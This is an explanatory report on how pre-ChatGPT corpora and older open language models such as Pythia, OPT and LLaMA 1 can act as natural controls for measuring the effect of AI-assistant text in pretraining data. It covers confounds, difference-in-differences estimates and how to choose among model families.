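# Using pre-ChatGPT corpora and older open language models as natural controls

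## What a natural control is and why researchers want one

A language model is a program that estimates how a text will continue. Developers train it on a large collection of text, and for most of the technology's history people wrote nearly all of that text. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a growing share has come from AI assistants. When a researcher finds some behaviour in a recent model, such as answering questions politely or calling itself an AI, they therefore cannot immediately tell whether it comes from human writing or from the output of other models.

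One way to find out is to use a natural control, which is an existing model or corpus that predates the text of AI assistants but wasn't built for the comparison. The usual candidates are OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and LLaMA 1, the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and archives of web pages from before 2022.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and models process text in this form. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining therefore lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$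 over the whole corpus, and this formula has no term for users, questions or helpfulness.

Most of the text comes from web crawls, which are collections of pages that a program saves as it follows links. The best-known crawl, Common Crawl, is a public archive released in dated snapshots. The quantities are very large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

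A base model is a model after pretraining and before any post-training. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which the base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and followed by similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 after post-training, answered the same request by explaining that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page. On a web page, a line like that could easily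 belong to a list of exercises.

Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes three steps for InstructGPT. First, paid labelers wrote examples of good replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Labelers then ranked alternative outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. These steps used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining, so OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone.

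### How assistant text gets into pretraining data

Assistant text means text that an AI assistant has written, or text in the form of a user's request and an assistant's reply. Some of it gets into pretraining data by accident. People publish articles that a chatbot drafted, paste its answers into forums and post whole conversations, and the next crawl collects those pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

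Developers also add such text on purpose. Some ask a language model to rephrase web pages and then pretrain on the results. *FineInstructions (2026)* describes a way to turn ordinary pretraining documents into billions of pairs of instructions and answers, enough to pretrain a model from scratch on nothing else. Olmo 3 has a stage called midtraining, between the main pretraining run and post-training, in which Ettinger and colleagues include instruction data and traces of step-by-step reasoning "to lay groundwork for post-training". The resulting model is still usually called a base model.

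In this report, contamination means assistant text in pretraining data, but most of the literature uses the word for leaked test questions. A dataset can have almost no leaked test questions and still be written entirely by a language model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study of rephrased web text, includes an audit for test-set leakage that flags any document sharing a run of ten consecutive units of text with a test item. A language model had written all 10,546,863 documents, but in the worst case the audit flagged only 5,991 of them, or 0.057%.

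This matters to anyone who wants to know what post-training adds. The obvious way to find out is to measure a behaviour in both the assistant and its base model, then attribute the difference to post-training. But if the base model was trained on many assistant replies, this method underestimates the effect of post-training. Some of what seems to come from pretraining then comes from someone else's post-training, through assistant replies on the web.

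### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim with this problem is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment (their word for what post-training does) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to make an assistant. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen replies, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

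Later work has both disputed the hypothesis and tried to make it precise. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples fixes a model's style, whereas its performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning keeps improving as the examples increase. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the original wording left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and they offer a measure instead. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

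$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Their estimates can be strikingly small. A program of 4,358 bits, less than a typed page, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help.

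This makes the idea clearer, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. The formula takes the parameters as given, so $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same whether the useful information in $\theta$ came from textbooks or from ChatGPT transcripts. The models in these experiments, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, date from 2025. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the end of the first training stage, which for Olmo 3 excluded the instruction data used in midtraining but not any assistant text already in the web crawls.

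If a base model follows instructions after little or no extra training, one possible explanation is that it learned enough from human writing. The web has always held questions with helpful answers, and Zhou and colleagues drew 600 of their 1,000 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow. Another is that the model's original training data included thousands of conversations in which an assistant follows a user's instructions, and the extra training only brought out what it had learned from them. Both explanations predict that a recent base model will be easy to turn into an assistant. Their predictions differ for a model that was never trained on assistant text, so experiments on recent models alone can't show which explanation is right.

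Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, which would make it less surprising for a model to follow instructions after slight or odd adjustments, as theirs did. As a precaution, they ran the experiments on two models. Llama-2-7B is the more capable, but they could not rule out deliberate instruction data in its pretraining. OLMo-7B-Feb2024 is weaker, but its developers had intentionally included none. The results were similar, which is reassuring about deliberate additions, though a crawler may still have picked up instruction data by accident.

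### Clean ablations and natural controls

The direct test is a clean ablation: train two models identically, except that one corpus contains assistant text and the other does not, and compare them. Architecture, tokenizer, number of tokens and training recipe all stay fixed, so any reliable difference in behaviour comes from the assistant text. (Even here somebody has to find the assistant text before removing it, and has to put something else in its place to keep the token counts equal.)

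Money is the main obstacle to an ablation, which needs two models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the run that produced their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million. Small models are far cheaper to train, but they may be too weak to show the behaviour in question, whatever their training data. Researchers only have to download and run a natural control, and it may be much larger than anything a university group could train.

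The saving comes at the price of holding almost nothing fixed. Write $b(a, r)$ for how strongly a base model shows some behaviour, where $a$ is 1 if its pretraining data included assistant text and 0 if not, and $r$ stands for everything else about the model. A clean ablation measures $b(1, r) - b(0, r)$. Comparing a new model with an old one measures

$$b(1, r_{\text{new}}) - b(0, r_{\text{old}}) = [\,b(1, r_{\text{new}}) - b(0, r_{\text{new}})\,] + [\,b(0, r_{\text{new}}) - b(0, r_{\text{old}})\,].$$

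The left bracket is the effect of assistant text, which the researcher wants to measure. The right bracket contains the confounds, all the other differences between the models that could produce the same result. Researchers can't separate the two without $b(0, r_{\text{new}})$, the score of a modern model trained without assistant text, and they can observe that score only by training such a model.

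Suppose a new base model follows 60% of requests and an old one follows 20%. If a modern model trained without assistant text would have followed 50%, assistant text accounts for 10 of the 40 points. If it would have followed only 20%, assistant text accounts for all 40. The observed scores are consistent with both cases. Researchers can, however, easily compare two old models with each other. ChatGPT text can't explain a gap between two models that both predate it, so this comparison gives some idea of how large a gap other differences between models can produce.

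### The comparison with old steel

Physicists have had a similar problem with metal. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after the first nuclear tests the air contained radioactive fallout, traces of which ended up in the steel. These traces are harmless for most uses, but they interfere with instruments that detect very faint radiation. So builders of these instruments turned to steel made before the tests, often taken from old ships, as Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes.

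In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, to pre-nuclear steel. They regard it as "relatively" clean, and point out that nobody can rule out training on other language models' output for newer base models such as Llama or Mistral.

Milička and colleagues' experiment also shows the limits of the likeness. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, let it continue, and measured how far its continuation differed from the real one along six dimensions of style, using the variation between two parts of the same human text as the unit. On English, davinci-002 did very well, especially on the dimension that separates references that depend on the situation from references the text spells out, where most other models failed. They think this is probably because davinci-002 had no post-training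 and no synthetic data from earlier models. But the result can't separate these two explanations, since most of the other models had been through post-training. The best overall score came from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, which belongs to the group of models whose training data they had called uncertain.

This would be odd with steel, because a plate from a 1910s warship does the same job as a modern plate and differs, for the physicist's purposes, only in its radioactivity. Llama 3.1 and davinci-002 differ in many ways, so the ranking doesn't show whether assistant text harms a base model's style. It may do no harm, or it may do harm that the newer model's other advantages outweigh. The steel trade's closer equivalent to the clean ablation is custom-made low-background steel and titanium, which Electronic Design reports can now replace salvaged ship metal.

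Four confounds matter most when the control is an old language model. The most obvious is scale. Newer models usually have more parameters and train on more tokens, so a small old model may fail at a task because it is not capable enough. Data quality has also changed, because developers now filter, deduplicate and select web pages far more carefully, which changes the human-written part of the corpus too. The two models' tokenizers may split the same sentence differently, which makes their losses per token incomparable and may make one model handle a given prompt format worse. Finally, the training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data and added stages such as midtraining, can change what a model does even when the text is the same.

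## Deciding which claims an older model can test

### What goes into the gap

Each of the four confounds can have its own term in the formula for the difference between a new base model and an old one:

$$b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} = A + S + D + T + R + I.$$

Here $A$ is how much the old model's score would have changed if its developers had added assistant text and altered nothing else. $S$, $D$, $T$ and $R$ are the corresponding changes for scale, the human-written data, the tokenizer and the training recipe. $I$, the interaction, is the remaining difference that arises because the changes happened together.

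The interaction is easy to forget, but it can be the largest term. Suppose a small old model follows 20% of requests. Adding assistant text alone would raise this to 22%, and enlarging the model alone would raise it to 25%. Doing both would raise it to 60%, because only a large model can learn much from the conversations. Of the 40-point gap, $A$ accounts for 2 points, $S$ for 5 and $I$ for 33. Assistant text therefore adds 2 points in the small model and 35 in the large one (from 25% to 60%). Questions about today's models are usually about the effect in the large model.

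The gap between the old and modern models' scores equals the effect of assistant text only if a modern model trained without that text would score the same as the old one. This is rarely believable, but a weaker assumption is often enough. If the other changes since the old model did not lower the score, the modern model without assistant text would score at least as high as the old one, and the gap is an upper limit on the effect of assistant text. That assumption is reasonable for following instructions or solving problems, but not for a behaviour such as repeating insults, which newer data filters may reduce.

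Researchers can also estimate some of the other terms. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did so with 56 base models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + y_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is accuracy on a test, $C$ is training compute (roughly 6 times parameters times tokens), $c$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, $y_0$ is chance accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

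The regression removes most of $S$ and leaves everything else in $\theta$. It wasn't meant as a test of assistant text, and its dividing date is a year after ChatGPT's release, so some of the models it counts as older may also have been trained on assistant text.

### Positive and negative results

Suppose an old base model follows 30% of requests and a new one follows 45%. The old model's result refutes the claim that a model needs to train on assistant text to follow requests at all, because its corpus contained none. Confounds such as size and tokenizer could explain the gap between the two models, but they don't affect this conclusion, which depends only on the old model and its corpus.

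The conclusion holds only if the old corpus is clean and the test counts the right thing. For example, a test that counts every reply containing "I can't" as a refusal would include an old model's story about a boy who says "I can't swim".

Even when both conditions hold, the 30% doesn't show how much assistant text contributes to the new model's 45%. Assistant text could account for all 15 points of the gap or none of them. So "not necessary" is a much weaker finding than "not involved", and it is the only one of the two that doesn't require assumptions about the confounds.

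Now suppose that the old model follows 2% of requests and the new one still follows 45%. A modern model trained without assistant text might also follow 2%, in which case the text accounts for the 43-point difference. Or perhaps it would follow 45%, and the old model was below the capability floor, the level of general ability a model needs to show the behaviour. A negative result is therefore weak evidence on its own.

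An older model can also fail because of the test's format. Every Pythia model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried scored no better than chance on the usual version of MMLU, which lists four lettered answers and asks for one of them. When the researchers instead checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models no longer outperformed the older ones. They conclude that newer models do better on the usual version largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they know more.

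This shows that a negative result can come from missing text that has nothing to do with assistants. People were writing multiple-choice exams long before 2022, and a corpus with more of them would have helped the Pythia models regardless of who wrote the exams.

Another way to look for missing ability is to follow one model through its training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gave the same 40 test items to Pythia-410M at 34 checkpoints and to OLMo 2 1B, a newer base model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 32. If a behaviour is absent only because the model is weak, it should become more common as the model improves. This check is useful because the data, tokenizer and architecture stay the same throughout a run. But a model with 410 million parameters is still weak when its training ends, so a flat curve can't show what a model thirty times larger would have done with the same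 text.

### What changed in pretraining data after ChatGPT

Leaked ChatGPT conversations are only one part of the difference between old and new corpora, although researchers often call that difference "ChatGPT contamination". Developers now also add instruction data and rewritten documents on purpose, and filter out text they consider unsafe.

Alibaba's Qwen2 models have at least two of these features by design. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say they pretrained most of the family on 7 trillion tokens. They used earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality data and to write some of the pretraining data. As with previous Qwen models, they also added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" during pretraining to improve instruction following and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. These choices could explain why the base version of Qwen2 answers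 a request politely, even if its developers never accidentally crawled a ChatGPT transcript.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team gives a different account in *Gemma 2* (2024). The team filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", hoping to make harmful output less likely from the base models as well as from the assistants.

Safety filtering belongs in $D$ because it changes which human-written text the model is trained on and adds no assistant text, but it could still make a base model behave more like an assistant. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 exchanges in which one person asks another for dangerous information, and the second person gives it in 900 of them and declines in 100, a refusal rate of 10%. If a filter removes 800 of the exchanges with dangerous answers and none of the refusals, 200 exchanges remain and the refusal rate in the training data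 rises to 50%.

Gemma 2 also differs from most old models in its training. The team trained the 27-billion-parameter version in the ordinary way, but trained the two smaller versions by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token, rather than learning only from the token that came next. If the teacher has picked up an assistant's habits, the small model could acquire some of them even when it trains only on human documents.

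Filtering can also make web data more like the material used to train assistants, even if people wrote every page. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the makers of DCLM-Baseline, a well-known web dataset, used a popular post-training dataset as a reference for deciding which pages to keep.

The parts of this bundle also differ in concentration. Šekrst counted the phrase "As an AI language model" in several corpora. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. In Dolma v1.7, a later corpus that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 730 times in 2.6 trillion. In the instruction data that OLMo 2's developers used for post-training, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion. At that rate, a developer who added one billion tokens of similar data to pretraining would add more copies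 of the phrase than all of Dolma contains.

Šekrst expected OLMo 2's base model, trained on a later corpus, to use more of the vocabulary with which assistants deny being conscious, but reports that it did not. Because Dolma contains only tiny amounts of such text, this result is evidence about accidental leakage at that level. It is much weaker evidence about a base model like Qwen2, whose developers deliberately included instruction data.

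An old model mostly lacks all of these ingredients, so comparing it with a new one can test their combined effect but not their individual effects. If a new model refuses 50% of dangerous requests and an old one refuses 10%, instruction data might account for 30 points of the difference and filtering for 10, or the reverse. More old models wouldn't help, because none of them has one ingredient without the others. To separate the effects, researchers need recent models that differ in one ingredient, or ablations that add one ingredient at a time.

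An old model is therefore a good test of whether human writing is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers often run the comparison to find out whether leaked ChatGPT conversations cause the behaviour, but it tests that claim poorly.

### Comparing old models with each other

A within-era comparison uses two models that predate ChatGPT to estimate how large a gap the confounds can produce. Suppose two old models follow 12% and 28% of requests. The confounds have produced a 16-point gap without any assistant text. If a new model follows 40%, it leads the better old model by only 12 points, less than the gap between the old models, so there is little reason to attribute its lead to assistant text. If the new model follows 75%, its lead is 47 points, almost three times the gap between the old models, and ordinary differences between models seem a less likely explanation.

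The 16 points are only a lower bound on how large the confounds can be. Two old models may be similar in size and trained on similar web pages, while the new model may have been trained on ten times as much text. The comparison is most informative when the old models differ from each other in the same ways that the new model differs from them. For instance, comparing a small and a large model from the same old family suggests how much scale alone can change the behaviour. If the behaviour hardly changes, scale becomes a weaker explanation for the new model's lead, at least within the range of sizes the old family covers.

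### Comparing two changes

Economists often compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference in differences. If one town raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring town does not, they compare how employment changed in each, so a difference that existed before the raise cancels out.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied this method to the Pythia models. They wanted to know how much training on a batch of text improves a model's prediction of that same text, which would require knowing how well the model would have predicted it without that training. Let $\overline{Y}_c(g)$ be the average score at checkpoint $c$ on texts from the batch used at step $g$, and $\overline{Y}_c(\infty)$ the average score on texts that the model never trains on. Their estimate is

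$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\overline{Y}_c(g) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\overline{Y}_c(\infty) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big),$$

the improvement on the batch minus the improvement on the unused texts over the same period.

Simply comparing scores on the two sets of texts at checkpoint $c$ would require both sets to come from the same distribution. If the unused texts were harder, the resulting difference in scores would look like memorisation. Difference in differences requires only parallel trends, the assumption that scores on both sets would have changed by the same amount without training on the batch. Lesci and colleagues show that this assumption is strictly weaker, because texts from the same distribution would also have parallel trends.

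For assistant text, the two changes are the gains from post-training in an old family and in a new one:

$$\big(b_{\text{old}}^{\text{assistant}} - b_{\text{old}}^{\text{base}}\big) - \big(b_{\text{new}}^{\text{assistant}} - b_{\text{new}}^{\text{base}}\big).$$

If the new base model has already learned some of an assistant's behaviour from its pretraining data, post-training should have less to add. Suppose post-training raises the old family from 10% to 80% and the new family from 50% to 97%. The gains are 70 and 47 points, a difference of 23. The two base models are 40 points apart, so this method attributes 23 of those points to assistant text and the other 17 to the confounds.

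The calculation assumes that post-training would have added 70 points to the new family too if its base model had never read assistant text. It also assumes that the new assistant would still have reached 97%, because post-training teaches the same behaviour either way. A clean modern base model would then have scored 27%, and 50 minus 27 is 23.

The first assumption is less plausible when scores are near 100%, since a model that starts at 50% can't gain 70 points. One remedy is to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Post-training multiplied the old family's odds by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1, and the new family's by about 32, from 1:1 to 97:3. If post-training multiplies odds by a constant factor, a clean modern base model would have scored about 47%, and assistant text adds only 3 points. The estimate is therefore 23 points or 3 depending on the scale, and the data can't determine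 which scale is right. A test on which even the assistants score well below 100% is safer.

Lesci and colleagues' method also assumes that training has no effect before it happens. Subtracting a base model's score from its assistant's score requires a similar assumption, which fails if the pretraining data includes instruction data. Difference in differences estimates how far the assumption fails by using an old model family, where it should hold, for comparison.

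Companies also post-train their models in different ways, so a larger gain in the old family may only mean that its post-training was more thorough. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both base models the same extra training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older and newer models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers infer that the newer models' pretraining had already included these kinds of task.

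They supported this reading with an experiment on the older models alone. They gave some the extra training, left the rest unchanged, and found a gap much like the one between new and old models. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because they produced the gap by adding the suspected cause. The experiment concerns practice at particular tasks, though, so researchers would have to repeat it with assistant text to learn about an assistant's manner or character.

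### The origin of the assistant's character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Assistant Axis* whether the helpful character of a typical assistant first forms in post-training or grows out of something in the base model. An older model could help answer this question.

They had assistants answer questions in their normal manner and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They then took the average activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) for the normal manner and subtracted the average for the roles. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations, a technique called steering, pushes the model towards or away from its usual assistant character.

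To find out where the axis comes from, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times each at every steering strength. When steered towards the assistant, they described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, more traits such as friendliness, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters already present in base models, and that post-training later adds associations with being an AI.

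The experiment is good evidence that the direction already has a meaning before post-training. It doesn't establish whether that meaning comes from human writing, because both base models date from 2024. They may have learned about helpful characters from therapists and consultants, or from many examples of AI assistants, whose patience and good manners then became linked to the most similar human professions. The openings also make a description of a person more likely, since people are by far the most likely to write "My job is to". A base model could therefore describe a therapist even if much of what it had learned about helpfulness came from chatbots. Safety filtering may also have made the human characters in Gemma 2's data more harmless than people on the web are.

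A suitable control would be LLaMA 1 together with Vicuna, an assistant that other researchers made by training LLaMA 1 on conversations with ChatGPT. One could steer LLaMA 1 with the axis from Vicuna, using the same openings. If therapists and consultants became more common, the link between the assistant and helpful people would not require assistant text in pretraining, and Lu and colleagues' account would be considerably stronger. If steering had no effect, LLaMA 1 might lack the link or might represent characters less clearly than a larger modern model. The ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training would not invalidate the test, because they determine only the steering direction, and LLaMA 1's response would still depend on what it had learned before ChatGPT.

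## Choosing an older model family

LLaMA 1 suits the steering experiment because an assistant built from it already exists. For other questions, researchers need a corpus they can search or copies of a model saved throughout its training, and no old family offers everything. The table compares the usual candidates. Sizes are parameter counts, with M for million, B for billion and T for trillion.

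| Family | Data cutoff | Corpus | Is the corpus public? | Training tokens | Sizes | Tokenizer | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 at the latest | WebText | No | Not published | 124M to 1.5B | Its own | None |
| GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | August 2020 | The Pile | Yes | About 400B, about 470B | 6B, 20B | GPT-2's, its own | 30 or more |
| OPT | September 2021 | Books, stories, news, Reddit, part of the Pile | No | About 300B | 125M to 175B | GPT-2's | 2 or more |
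| BLOOM | 2022, before ChatGPT | ROOTS | In part | About 366B | 560M to 176B | Its own, multilingual | 8 or more |
| Pythia | August 2020 | The Pile, standard or deduplicated | Yes | 300B | 70M to 12B | GPT-NeoX's | 154 |
| LLaMA 1 | Web crawls 2020, Wikipedia August 2022 | Web, code, books, reference works | No, but its sources are | 1.0T or 1.4T | 7B to 65B | Its own | None |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | Undisclosed mix | No | 2.0T | 7B to 70B | LLaMA 1's | None |
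| davinci-002 | September 2021, according to OpenAI | Undisclosed | No | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI's | None |

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) gives a checkpoint count for each of the earlier model families. Each count is for the model with the fewest checkpoints in its family, so some models have more.

### What the Pile contains

GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, and OPT was trained on part of it. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe the Pile as a mostly English corpus of about 825 gibibytes from 22 sources. They repeated the sources they considered better, so a full pass through the corpus includes Wikipedia three times but the Common Crawl pages once.

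With these repetitions, research papers, court opinions, patents and similar professional writing make up about 37% of the text. Web pages account for 28%, books for 15%, computer code for 8% and Stack Exchange for 5%. The rest includes film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron and chat logs from support channels for the Ubuntu operating system. Unusually, the mixture contains nearly as much biomedical writing as Common Crawl text.

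According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), EleutherAI collected all of the Pile's data before 1 September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with Šekrst finding no instance of "As an AI language model" in the Pile.

The Pile contains many helpful answers. Its Stack Exchange part holds 15.6 million documents, each a question followed by up to three answers with at least three upvotes. Another part consists of mathematics problems and solutions that a DeepMind program generated from rules. No language model wrote any of this text, but it teaches a model to follow a question with an answer. A Pythia model that answers a question has therefore trained on many examples of question answering, none of which came from an AI assistant.

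### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia to study how models change with size and training, not to get the best performance out of each model. Pythia comes in eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Every size trained on the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2.1 million tokens. If the 12B model shows a behaviour that the 1B model lacks, different training text can't be the reason.

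Each model has 154 checkpoints. One was saved before training, ten during the first 512 steps (after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512), and the other 143 after every thousandth step until the end. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text used in each step. A researcher who finds that a behaviour appears between steps 40,000 and 41,000 can inspect the 2 billion tokens the model trained on between those steps.

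The range of model sizes matters as much as the number of checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models do better on questions whose terms are common in the training data. They found this effect only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so a study of the 410M model alone would probably have missed it.

Every Pythia size comes in two versions, one trained on the standard Pile and one on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer. (Šekrst's figure of 383 billion presumably comes from a different tokenizer.) Training stopped at 300 billion tokens, so the standard models were not trained on about a tenth of the corpus. The first version of the paper called this one full pass, but the later version of *Pythia* (2023) corrects this and urges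 researchers to use the reconstructed batches. Searching the Pile can therefore rule out that Pythia was trained on a phrase, but it can't confirm that the standard models were. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

The two versions of Pythia, trained with and without deduplicated data, provide a ready-made comparison within the same era. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard tests, although other researchers have reported benefits with other corpora. Deduplication is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between Pythia and a newer model on similar tasks.

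Researchers can also change the data at the end of a Pythia training run. Biderman and colleagues took checkpoints of four models with 21 billion tokens of training left, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. This reduced gender bias as measured by a benchmark. One could insert assistant text in the same way, but the result would only show the effect of such text in the last 7% of training.

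### OPT

OPT pairs well with Pythia because several of its models have almost exact Pythia counterparts. For example, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B have the same number of layers, the same width and about the same number of training tokens, so they make a good within-era comparison for every confound except scale.

OPT and Pythia share much of their training text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a corpus of about 180 billion tokens, made up of unpublished books, story-like web pages, news articles crawled up to 28 September 2021, Reddit conversations and eight parts of the Pile. Those parts are Common Crawl, OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to), Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, film subtitles, the discussion site Hacker News, patents and DeepMind's mathematics problems. They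 make up about 43% of the Pile by raw size. Zhang and colleagues left out the rest, partly because it made training less stable.

The Reddit conversations set OPT apart. Reddit threads branch when several people answer the same comment, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain in each thread, which removed about 66% of the text. The remaining text looks much like a chat log, with people taking turns to reply, and this seems to have affected OPT's dialogue. On ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between people, OPT-175B's replies overlapped with the real ones about as much as those of BlenderBot 1, a chatbot with extra training on dialogue (scores of 0.185 and 0.183). The prompts only labelled the speakers as "Person 1" and "Person 2". Zhang and colleagues suspected that the test set had leaked into the training data, but found no sign of it in the corpus, and a hidden test set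 gave a similar result.

OPT is the best choice for studying what a model can learn from human conversation. But Meta didn't release its training corpus, so researchers can inspect the public sources but not the exact text used.

### GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM

OpenAI never released WebText, the web pages on which it trained GPT-2, so nobody outside the company can search it for assistant text. WebText can't contain ChatGPT's replies, though, because OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Outside researchers also can't search WebText for the human writing from which GPT-2 learned a behaviour. OpenWebText2 imitates WebText's method of selecting pages, but it can give only a rough idea of what WebText contains. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is mainly useful for first trials that need little compute.

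GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, falls within Pythia's range of sizes, but GPT-NeoX is larger. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) presents a model with 20 billion parameters, the largest in the table with a fully public corpus. It shares Pythia's tokenizer, so researchers can check a trend from 70M to 12B against one more point, allowing for GPT-NeoX's longer training.

BLOOM is the obvious choice for languages other than English. BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built the model (*BLOOM*, 2022). *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) documents its training corpus, which combines 498 datasets in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Anyone can download 223 of the datasets, and researchers can apply for access to the others. Only about 30% of the corpus's 1.61 terabytes is English, so BLOOM was trained on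 less English than its 176 billion parameters suggest.

### Release dates and data cutoffs

Meta released LLaMA 1 in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, but most of its training text is years older. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67% of the data came from Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and another 15% from C4, a cleaned version of the April 2019 snapshot. The Wikipedia text dates from June to August 2022.

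"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" gives no dates for the code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts that make up 9% of the data. Stack Exchange is the main concern because people began posting ChatGPT's answers on such sites soon after its release. But Stack Exchange makes up only 2% of the data, and Meta spent about five months developing the models, so the data was probably collected before ChatGPT came out.

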